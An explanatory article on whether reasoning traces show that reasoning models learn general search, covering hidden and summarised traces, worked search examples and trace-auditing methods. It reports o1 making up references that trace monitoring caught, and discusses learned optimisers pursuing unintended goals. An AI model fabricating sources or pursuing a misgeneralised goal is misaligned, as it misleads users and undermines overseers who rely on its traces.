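# Whether reasoning traces can show how reasoning models generalise

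## Background: reasoning models and their hidden traces

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can include an attempt, a check that fails and a fresh start. Some people conclude from such traces that training has taught the models a general search procedure, which generates candidate steps, evaluates them and abandons bad ones, and which works on problems unlike those in training. This is hard to check because most leading developers hide the traces, and even a complete trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

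### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again, so each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. Developers first set them in pretraining, adjusting them on an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next token well.

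A model's own output feeds back into it, so writing down intermediate results can help because later steps can use them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how researchers took advantage of this in 2022. Ordinary language models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models produce the steps without such a prompt.

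Developers usually get this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The simplest version for reasoning models uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with a trace followed by an answer. A checker marks the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

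Given a problem *x*, the model produces a trace *z* and an answer *y*. Training of this kind increases the average reward *r(x, y)* over the traces and answers that the model samples. The reward does not include *z*, so the trace matters only through its effect on the chance of a correct *y*. Training therefore reinforces whatever text happened to precede correct answers, which may be sound working, a wrong step that the model later recovered from, or a harmless verbal habit.

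Developers can add terms to the reward, such as ones that favour short or readable traces, and they seldom publish their full training methods. But a reward based only on answers does not require a faithful trace, one that reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. He said it was possible but put the chances at "not very high".

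### How the trace came to be hidden

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compared o1 with the company's earlier model, GPT-4o, on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the trace. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one failed, though whether this amounts to search is disputed.

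The announcement included chains of thought for a few problems that OpenAI had picked. For everything else, ChatGPT users would see a model-written summary. The raw trace, the text exactly as o1 wrote it, became a hidden trace, which only the developer can read.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the trace. It wanted to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the company said, it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. A trace without that training may contain material unsuitable for publication, and OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought". It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

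The system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), which describes the model's safety tests, gives an idea of what monitoring traces can catch. OpenAI had another model read the traces and outputs for about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and it flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In some of these, o1 had made up information, usually references to articles or books, and its trace contained signs of this that a user who saw only the answer would have missed. But OpenAI called it an open research question whether traces accurately reflect a model's thinking, and its case for monitoring assumed that they are faithful and legible.

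The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train on the trace, but it does not by itself explain why outside developers and researchers should not read it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they provide the full chain of thought. A companion guide, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), explains that the raw text is provided for analysis and safety research, and advises developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developers' private instructions. OpenAI thus addressed the risk to users while still giving researchers the text. Traces from its strongest models might contain more dangerous detail, but competitive advantage seems to be a large part of why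 OpenAI treats them differently.

On the day o1 launched, the software developer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop rivals from training their models on o1's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's developer guide now explicitly lists "safeguards against distillation" as a reason for discarding stored reasoning when a customer switches mid-conversation to another model family or a less capable model.

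OpenAI charged developers for the hidden tokens as output, yet someone who ran a complex prompt could not see how the model had handled it. Willison called this "a big step backwards". Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that paying developers did not receive even the summary shown to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its whole token allowance on reasoning, in which case the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

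Other companies have also come to show less of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Most of the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a developer named McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text.

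### What outsiders receive

Reasoning now reaches outsiders in several forms, which differ greatly in their value as evidence.

A trace is most informative as raw text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a field called `reasoning_content`, which carries the chain of thought alongside the answer. Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* describes a field of the same name for Kimi K3, whose reasoning is always on. Both are Chinese companies known for open-weight models. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can record every token, so they need not trust a developer's server to pass the trace on unaltered. They can also inspect the network's internal activity, which hosted services like these don't allow.

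A summary is a separate text that describes the reasoning trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that a different model from the one the customer uses writes the summary, and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Several of Anthropic's current models may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI provides summaries on request, but may require organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models.

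A token count measures only how much the model wrote. OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a Gemini model uses 1,525 tokens in total on the simple equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, 886 of them for thinking, so a long trace need not mean a hard problem. The count also doesn't show whether the model explored alternatives, checked one solution many times or rambled.

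One of these forms is the encrypted block. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task over several requests, but the developer does not want the customer to read it. So the server encrypts the reasoning before sending it to the customer, whose software returns it, still encrypted, with the next request. In Anthropic's system, this block is called a signature and holds the full trace. Customers may therefore have complete traces on their own disks that they cannot read.

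Some responses include no reasoning text. The developer may have withheld the trace, or the model may not have produced one. Google Cloud and Anthropic both note that their models sometimes answer simple requests without thinking.

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer and model | Readable reasoning | By default | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary | No summary | Token count; encrypted reasoning if the server does not store the conversation |
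| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Summary by a different model | Empty text field | Encrypted full trace; thinking counts towards billed output |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon | Summary | Summary in the Agent Studio console; on request in code | Token count |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Chain of thought as text | Text | Length can be counted from the text |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Reasoning as text | Text | Length can be counted from the text |
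| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Raw trace | Available to whoever runs the model | Open weights |

Google's cloud guide says that users of Agent Studio, a web console, can inspect "the full thinking process", but later describes the same panel as showing summarised steps. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide that covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, states more clearly that customers pay for the full thoughts but the API returns only a summary. It is therefore safest to treat any readable reasoning from Gemini as a summary. *Gemini thinking* also describes encrypted "thought signatures" like Anthropic's.

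### What a summary can lose

Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking. That may well be enough for a customer who wants to know why a program failed, but someone who wants to know whether the model searches needs the details that a good summary leaves out.

Suppose a model is solving a number puzzle. In the raw trace, it puts a 4 in the corner and reaches a contradiction six lines later. It then tries a 7, which also fails, and tries the 4 again without mentioning the first attempt. After that, it writes down a 9 and checks it. A fair summary might read: "I tested several values for the corner and found that 9 meets every condition." This is accurate, but it omits how far the model pursued each failed branch and what made it stop. It also omits the repeated 4, which counts against the idea that the model searched in an orderly way and kept track of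 what it had ruled out. The same summary would also fit a trace in which the model wrote down the 9 first and then went through the alternatives, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had found the answer by testing values or justified it afterwards.

Summaries sometimes keep a false start. In one of Google's samples for the quadratic equation above, the summary describes trying 1 and 4, rejecting them because they add up to 5, and then settling on 2 and 2. A reader cannot tell whether the raw trace contained other attempts, or whether the two pairs came up in that order. Anthropic's sample for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 consists of three divisions and the result, and it would probably look the same if the model had made a mistake and corrected it.

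The style of a summary can also mislead. The samples from OpenAI and Google are in the first person and sound like someone thinking aloud, so they are easy to mistake for the trace itself. When a separate model writes the summary, the wording may come from that model rather than the one under study. OpenAI also offers different summary settings for different models, some concise and some detailed, so one model may appear to explore more than another only because its summaries are longer.

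For closed models, outside researchers can only infer how much real summaries leave out, because measuring it requires raw traces paired with their summaries, and only the developers have both. The token count provides a crude check. For example, a 200-word summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning must omit most of what the model wrote.

A case from 2026 shows how easily a summary can be confused with the raw trace. In May an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. OpenAI had in fact released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another of the company's models. Mathematicians can check a proof without the raw trace, but they would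 need it to find out how many approaches the model had tried and dropped before it found one that worked, and whether it dropped them for good reasons.

A correct answer to a new problem is evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it succeeds on problems beyond those in its training. But the answer does not show whether the model used a general search process or a narrower method that happened to carry over. A faithful raw trace might help distinguish the two, but outsiders do not have raw traces for most of the strongest models. The question is therefore what anyone can know about how a reasoning model generalises, first with the raw trace and then without it.

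## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

The claim that reasoning models search can mean that their traces contain phrases such as "let me try something else". It can also mean that they run a procedure like a chess program's, which lists moves, scores the resulting positions and drops the bad ones. Finding such phrases is easy but explains little. Such a procedure could explain success on unfamiliar problems, but anyone who claims that models run one should be able to say what it consists of, where it runs and what evidence would count against the claim.

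### The parts of a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, split search into parts small enough to look for one at a time. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7.

A state is a position in the problem, here the numbers still available. A legal move turns one state into another. For example, multiplying 2 by 3 leads from {2, 3, 7} to {6, 7}, and adding them leads to {5, 7}. The frontier is the set of states that the search has reached but not yet explored. An evaluation estimates how promising each state is, for example by its distance from the target, to help decide which states to explore next and which to discard. A stopping rule ends the search when it reaches 13, exhausts the frontier or runs out of time.

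The standard search algorithms differ in the order in which they explore states. Breadth-first search takes the oldest state on the frontier, so it finishes one level before starting the next. Depth-first search takes the newest, so it follows one path to its end before backing up.

A general search process must also work on problems unlike those in training. The legal moves of Countdown don't apply to a geometry proof, so only the procedure carries over, and the model has to work out new states, moves and evaluations for each kind of problem. This makes failures hard to interpret, because a model may search properly and still fail if it evaluates the states of a geometry proof badly.

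### A graph worked by hand

A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows, or edges. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, gave small models a starting node *r* and two candidates, and asked which candidate a path of arrows from *r* would reach. Breadth-first search solves this by updating a set of nodes:

F(0) = {r}

F(d+1) = all nodes that one edge connects from some node in F(d)

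Suppose a graph has the edges r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, c→X, s→t, t→Y and s→Y, where X and Y are the candidates. One step from r reaches a and b, so F(1) = {a, b}. The next step gives F(2) = {c, d}. Node d has no outgoing edge, but c leads to X, so F(3) = {X} and the search stops. No path from r reaches Y, which is in a separate part of the graph that starts at s. In a graph with loops, the search would also need a list of visited nodes, or it could run forever.

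A much simpler method gives the same answer. In Cheng and Zhang's graphs, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one because of how the software generated them. A model could count the edges into each candidate and pick the one with fewer. Here X has one and Y has two, so this shortcut picks X without using *r*. Rewiring the graph can make the two methods give different answers.

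| Graph | Frontiers after *r* | Edges into X and Y | Search picks | Shortcut picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {a, b}, {c, d}, {X} | 1 and 2 | X | X |
| s→Y becomes s→X | {a, b}, {c, d}, {X} | 2 and 1 | X | Y |
| c→X becomes c→Y, and t→Y becomes t→X | {a, b}, {c, d}, {Y} | 1 and 2 | Y | X |

The shortcut fails on both edited graphs. Redirecting s→Y reverses only the cue, and swapping the ends of c→X and t→Y changes only the right answer. A thousand more graphs like the original would not have exposed the shortcut, because on those graphs it gives the same answers as the correct method.

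Networks can learn a heuristic that works on the kind of data they were trained on but fails elsewhere. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the network design behind language models, to mark which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks got nearly every graph entirely right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, which look simpler to a person, they got almost none right. The researchers traced this to a heuristic that predicts a connection between two nodes if both have many edges.

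### Where the search runs

A search can run in ordinary software outside the model. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), a program keeps the frontier in a queue, takes out the state with the highest score, lets the model act from there and stops when its budget runs out. This is clearly search, because each part is written explicitly in code, but the model only contributes moves to a procedure that the program controls. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) applies outside control to reasoning, choosing at each decision point which word or phrase will steer the model's next step.

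The model can also carry out the search in its trace, writing down states, abandoning some and returning to others. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 written Countdown searches, including dead ends. Only about 57% of these searches reached a solution. The model solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for a model trained only on ideal solutions, so it had learned something useful from the mistakes and recoveries. But its traces did not show the whole search, because the researchers had deliberately omitted the evaluations and the reasons for discarding states.

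In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on breadth-first and depth-first solutions to the same planning problems, then used a program to check whether each step in its traces was legal. With eight attempts per problem, the model produced at least one valid search of each type on 94.5% of problems. The researchers also located the first mistake in each failed trace from models of several sizes. Of 5,318 first mistakes, only 63 concerned which state to explore next, while about 92% occurred where the model had to record a new state or recognise one it had already visited.

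Both experiments trained models on searches generated by algorithms. They show that a language model can search in text, but they don't show that rewarding correct answers will teach it to search.

Finally, the search can take place in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examined small transformers trained on graph problems and found that they computed the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes at the same time, and enlarged these sets at each layer. None of this computation appears as text. The method became harder to learn as graphs grew, and adding parameters or having the model write out steps did not remove the difficulty.

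A claim about search therefore has to specify whether the search happens in the trace, in the activations or in code outside the model. A model may search in its activations even when its trace contains no alternatives, and a commercial product that tries many options may rely on outside code to do so.

### The dispute over o1

After o1 came out, much of the argument about search was about where the search happened. OpenAI had not explained how it got the model to switch approaches when one failed. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert described o1 as "doing an online search for the user".

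Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides, laid out four hypotheses about how OpenAI had built it:

- Guess and check: sample many traces, keep those that end in a correct answer and train on them. This is simple and scales well, but Rush and Ritter saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself.
- Process rewards: score intermediate steps as well as answers. Such scores help, though it was unclear whether they would be enough for planning.
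- Search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program: explore many branches with a guided search, then train the model on the results. This had a famous success behind it, but it is complex, and keeping many branches open is expensive. OpenAI's own comments also pointed away from it.
- Learning to correct: start from a failed trace, find a continuation that repairs it and train on the whole text. This would explain the visible corrections, at the price of complicated training and with little evidence so far.

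A popular reading at the time was that o1 did "implicit search". On this reading, reinforcement learning had taught it to answer questions by trying and abandoning ideas within a single trace, without a search tree or queue. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, fits this reading, but it also fits the possibility that o1 only wrote as if it were searching.

Lambert changed position within months. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers was enough, without an explicit search algorithm or a reward for each step. On this account, the search happened during training, as the learning algorithm tried out behaviours and reinforced those that led to correct answers.

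One obstacle to the proposal was OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with computing time per question, which seemed to require a search whose breadth the company could adjust. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could also get such a chart by sampling the model many times, grouping the answers by how long the model happened to write, and plotting the accuracy of each group. He also reported that "wait, let me check that" appeared repeatedly when his own team left a similar training run going for longer than usual. The proposal was more complicated than its headline suggested, however, because Lambert still assumed that OpenAI used other language models to find errors in failed traces and suggest better continuations.

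Others continued to favour explicit search. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, treated search as the way to implement o1's thinking. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to new tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, guessed that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, guided by a separate evaluator. The same article reported that a more expensive run scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task. Turning those samples into an answer required some form of outside selection, even if each sample was an ordinary trace.

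On the same day, OpenAI's Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL", and that o3 came from scaling this up. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes him alongside Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who called combining search with reinforcement learning a "dead end".

The best public evidence came from another company, DeepSeek-AI. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising branches and updates their scores based on how attempts turn out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the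 company gave up on this method partly because the model that scored unfinished solutions was too hard to train.

R1-Zero makes Lambert's account more plausible, since developers evidently can get this behaviour without an explicit search algorithm, but it does not show how OpenAI trained o1. Zhou's verdict looks too strong, because *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into reinforcement learning and reached an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters, with 5.7 times less computing time.

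The dispute was about outside code and training methods. Even if Lambert was right about both, o1 may have learned either a general search process, in its trace or its activations, or something narrower.

### Rival explanations of good performance

Apart from a general search process, there are three main candidates for why a reasoning model does well.

A reasoning model may have many heuristics, each suited to one domain. ARC Prize described ordinary language models in roughly this way, as stores of small programs that a prompt retrieves and runs. Such a heuristic can work very well within its range. The transformers in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) were almost perfect at finding connections in grid-shaped graphs but struggled with disconnected chains.

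The model may instead be imitating search, which here means writing text that resembles search without actually searching. Pretraining data contain many examples of people changing their minds, and a reward based only on answers can reinforce the phrases they use. The model that Li and colleagues trained also learned by copying, but it was searching, because its steps held up when a program replayed them.

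Training may also have made the model better at selecting among solutions that the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, could already reach. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that the gains come from sampling answers more efficiently on problems the base model can solve, with no fundamentally new ability. Comparisons of trained and base models over many attempts give direct evidence about this.

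| Explanation | Reasoning trace | Unfamiliar problems | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| General search process | Distinct candidates; checks that change what follows; few returns to rejected options. Possibly no visible sign if the search runs in the activations | Success survives new surface features and extends to greater depth, with a gradual decline | Representations of candidates and their value that recur across kinds of problem and affect the answer |
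| Bundle of domain heuristics | Fluent working whose method varies by topic | Good results while familiar cues hold, sharp drops when they fail | Separate mechanisms for separate domains; strong response to cues |
| Imitation of the look of search | The right phrases, but checks that seldom change anything and rejected options that return | No benefit from the search-like text | Little influence of the written candidates on the answer |
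| Better selection | Resembles the base model's more successful attempts | Success mostly where the base model succeeds given enough attempts | Mostly the base model's mechanisms, which the trained model uses more reliably |

Better selection differs from the others because it concerns where an ability came from. A base model might search properly once in fifty attempts, and reinforcement learning might make it do so nearly every time. The trained model would then have a general search process that reinforcement learning had not taught it. Where the process came from may not matter for predicting what the model will do on a new problem, but it should matter a good deal for predicting what more reinforcement learning will bring.

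A model can also mix heuristics and search. On one view, these are the ends of a spectrum with many partly search-like methods in between, and as problems become less familiar, a model's heuristics help less and it relies more on search. For example, Ye and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights of a simplified transformer split into a part that follows paths and a part that counts edges. Both can be present at once. Training on graphs within the network's reach strengthens the path-following part, and training on graphs beyond it strengthens the edge-counting part.

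Their simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle graphs in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes is up to 3^*L* steps long, but no longer. The limit is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. A three-layer network that fails at 30 steps may therefore have learned the correct algorithm as fully as three layers allow.

The spectrum view is probably right, and it makes a yes-or-no claim about search less useful. A claim that specifies a range can still be tested. For example, each part of this claim could turn out to be false: "After training on graphs of up to six steps, this model solves most twelve-step graphs, including those where the usual cues point to the wrong answer, and it does so without outside code, by generating and rejecting candidates in its trace."

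### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A prediction helps to decide between two explanations only if they disagree about it. Probability theory has a simple rule for this. Start with the odds of one explanation against another, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first divided by its probability under the second:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | search) / P(evidence | imitation)

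Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be searching or only imitating search, and then finds backtracking phrases in its trace. Suppose also that these phrases would appear with probability 0.9 if the model searches and 0.8 if it only imitates search. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability of search only from 50% to about 53%, because an imitating model would write the phrases nearly as often as a searching one.

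Now suppose the model is tested on much deeper problems than any in training. If a searching model would pass with probability 0.7 and an imitating one with probability 0.05, a pass gives a likelihood ratio of 14, which raises the probability that the model is searching from 50% to 93%. A failure gives a ratio of 0.3/0.95, which lowers that probability from 50% to 24%. A searching model can still fail because it loses track of its states or runs out of room.

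A model that has written "wait" once is likely to write it again whatever the cause, so later backtracking phrases add almost no evidence of search. Multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each of ten phrases in a long trace would treat them as independent and wrongly raise the probability of search to 76%.

The deeper test is strong evidence only if an imitating model has about a 0.05 chance of passing, and that figure depends on how well the tester has excluded other ways to pass. If similar deep problems were in the training data, an imitating model might pass half the time, and a success would then raise even odds only to 58%. The conclusion also depends on the starting point. With the original 0.05, a sceptic who began at 10% would move to 61%, which is a large change but short of conviction. The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation, because a test that is hard to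 pass by imitation may be easy to pass with a good heuristic.

Li and colleagues use the same arithmetic to describe how a model chooses between breadth-first and depth-first search. The odds stay the same as long as both algorithms would have written the same steps, and the first step on which they differ decides between them. Likewise, the useful steps for a reader of traces are those that a rival explanation would make unlikely.

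### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers were interested in learned search before reasoning models existed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

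Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for good parameters. Hubinger and colleagues asked when it would produce a network that is also one, and gave a toy model of the answer. Let *P* be the total effort available for training, *N* the number of situations that each need a different policy, and *x* the effort the trained system puts into each situation when it meets it. Producing a system capable of *x* costs *f(x)* in training effort, and training spreads the remainder over all *N* situations. The best *x* is the one that maximises

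(P − f(x)) / N + x

As *N* grows, each situation gets less advance preparation, while all of *x* still goes to the situation at hand. If *f(x)* were *x*², for example, the best *x* would be *N*/2 for as long as the training budget allowed. Varied tasks therefore favour systems that do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues added that a system has more scope for search if it can store and recall intermediate results. A reasoning trace lets a language model do this.

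The danger is that the learned objective may differ from the intended one. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, since both earn the same reward in training. If it learned to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. An agent that had memorised a few turns would probably get lost. General search makes a wrong goal more serious because the agent's skill at pursuing that goal carries over to the new setting.

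It is uncertain how far this applies to reasoning models, because a model might search carefully for the next step in a proof without having any lasting goal. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Success on a test of ability also does not show that a system has the intended goal. In their maze example, an agent that reaches the red object by an unfamiliar route has only shown that its navigation generalises.

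## Reading a trace for signs of search

Long traces are hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in them complained of repetition and poor structure, and several could not connect premises to conclusions once the text branched or corrected itself. To tell whether a trace contains a search, it is better to convert the trace into a record and check that record against the rules of the problem.

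### Turning a trace into a search record

The record marks each state and move, each verdict (a judgement that a state is promising, solved or dead) and each return to an earlier state. Four scores follow:

- **Legal moves:** the share of moves that the rules allow.
- **Correct verdicts:** the share of verdicts that are true of the state they refer to.
- **Coverage:** the share of the available options that the model tried.
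- **Needless revisits:** the share of steps that return to a settled state and add nothing.

Making 17 from 3, 4 and 5 is a puzzle small enough to check completely. The solver must use each number once and get a positive whole number at every step. There are nine possible first moves.

| Opening move | Numbers left | What they can make | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 7, 5 | 12, 2, 35 | Dead |
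| 4 − 3 | 1, 5 | 6, 4, 5 | Dead |
| 3 × 4 | 12, 5 | **17**, 7, 60 | Live |
| 3 + 5 | 8, 4 | 12, 4, 32, 2 | Dead |
| 5 − 3 | 2, 4 | 6, 2, 8 | Dead |
| 3 × 5 | 15, 4 | 19, 11, 60 | Dead |
| 4 + 5 | 9, 3 | 12, 6, 27, 3 | Dead |
| 5 − 4 | 1, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | Dead |
| 4 × 5 | 20, 3 | 23, **17**, 60 | Live |

Suppose a model writes the following trace, invented for this example. Only opening moves count as moves here, and the sums that follow are the evidence for the verdict.

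| Step | Text | Move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 4 = 7. With 5 that makes 12, 2 or 35. No. | Legal | Correct |
| 2 | 4 × 5 = 20. Adding 3 makes 23, too big. No. | Legal | Wrong: 20 − 3 = 17 |
| 3 | 3 + 5 = 8. With 4 that makes 12, 4, 32 or 2. No. | Legal | Correct |
| 4 | Wait, what about 3 + 4? 7 and 5 make 12. No. | Legal, needless revisit | Correct |
| 5 | 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 15 and 3. No. | Illegal: it leaves 15 and 4 | Not scored |
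| 6 | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17. Yes. | Legal | Correct |

Five of the six moves are legal (83%), and four of the five scored verdicts are correct (80%). The legal moves cover four of the nine options (44%), and one step in six is a needless revisit (17%). The final answer is correct, but the model discarded a solution at step 2 and succeeded only because the puzzle has a second one.

These scores need baselines. A model that called every state dead would judge seven of the nine states correctly, or 78%, so 80% is hardly impressive. Scoring live and dead states separately is more informative, since this trace gets all three verdicts on dead states right but only one of two on live states. The order of exploration can be compared with a program that tries the nine moves at random and judges each correctly. It would reach a live state after (9 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 3.3, moves on average,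 while this trace took six. Low coverage can be a good sign, because an expert might go straight to 3 × 4. It counts against a model mainly when the model gives up or declares a puzzle impossible.

For harder problems, the checker needs a solver or a game engine to say which states are live. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, did this for Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. A language model marked where each trace explored a candidate move, read out the replies, evaluated a position or backtracked, and arranged these steps in a tree. On 300 problems, its marks agreed with those of two human experts 93–98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then combined three measures into a search score:

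100 × (0.5 × (1 − waste) + 0.3 × first hit + 0.2 × (1 − rank))

Waste measures effort spent on wrong branches, first hit rewards starting with the correct move, and rank measures how late the correct move came up. These components are informative, though their weights in the search score are a choice. On easy problems with four moves to choose from, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 got 52.0% right and had a search score of 39.9. When it had to come up with its own candidates, its accuracy fell to 27.8% and its search score to 26.4. Most of the models searched more like an unguided program than like KataGo, a strong Go engine.

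A quicker method is to split a trace at words such as "wait" and label each block by its function. *ARBOR* (2026) objects that such measures do not record how a step depends on earlier ones. In the puzzle above, this method would count step 4 as reflection, although the step achieves nothing. Automatic labels also include the labelling model's mistakes, as *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) acknowledges, so anyone who uses them should check a sample by hand.

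### A search that models copied only in form

Correct arithmetic in a trace can make bad verdicts harder to notice. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. Each kind had its own program that generated both the training and test puzzles, so the model was not tested on a new kind of problem. Patel wrote a solver for each task, turned its steps into traces, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model by training it further on these worked demonstrations.

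| Task | Solver's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Unit conversion | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Distance of a falling object | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Substitution cipher | 1.00 | about 0.99 |
| Hidden rule on eight bits | 0.989 | 0.678 |
| Equations, operator seen in the examples | 0.951 | 0.83 |
| Equations, new operator | 0.206 | 0.18 |
| Cryptarithm, operator seen in the examples | 0.71 | 0.01–0.07 |
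| Cryptarithm, new operator | 0.59 | 0.02 |

In a cryptarithm, symbols stand for digits. In this version, the operator signs also have hidden meanings, and the numbers may be written backwards. No single equation determines a digit, so the solver tries assignments and backtracks when one contradicts an example. It answers 71% of the puzzles with familiar operators, and many of the others are ambiguous.

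Patel tried eleven designs for the cryptarithm traces, and accuracy never rose above 0.07. The share of traces that hit the length limit ranged from 1% to 87% across designs, with almost no effect on accuracy, so the length limit was not the main problem.

An audit of 7,566 lines from 100 traces located the fault in the verdicts on lines that eliminate candidates. These verdicts were correct only 16–57% of the time, depending on the type of line. The arithmetic on the same lines was correct 97–100% of the time, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted nearly all of them. In one example, the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and dropped the right operation.

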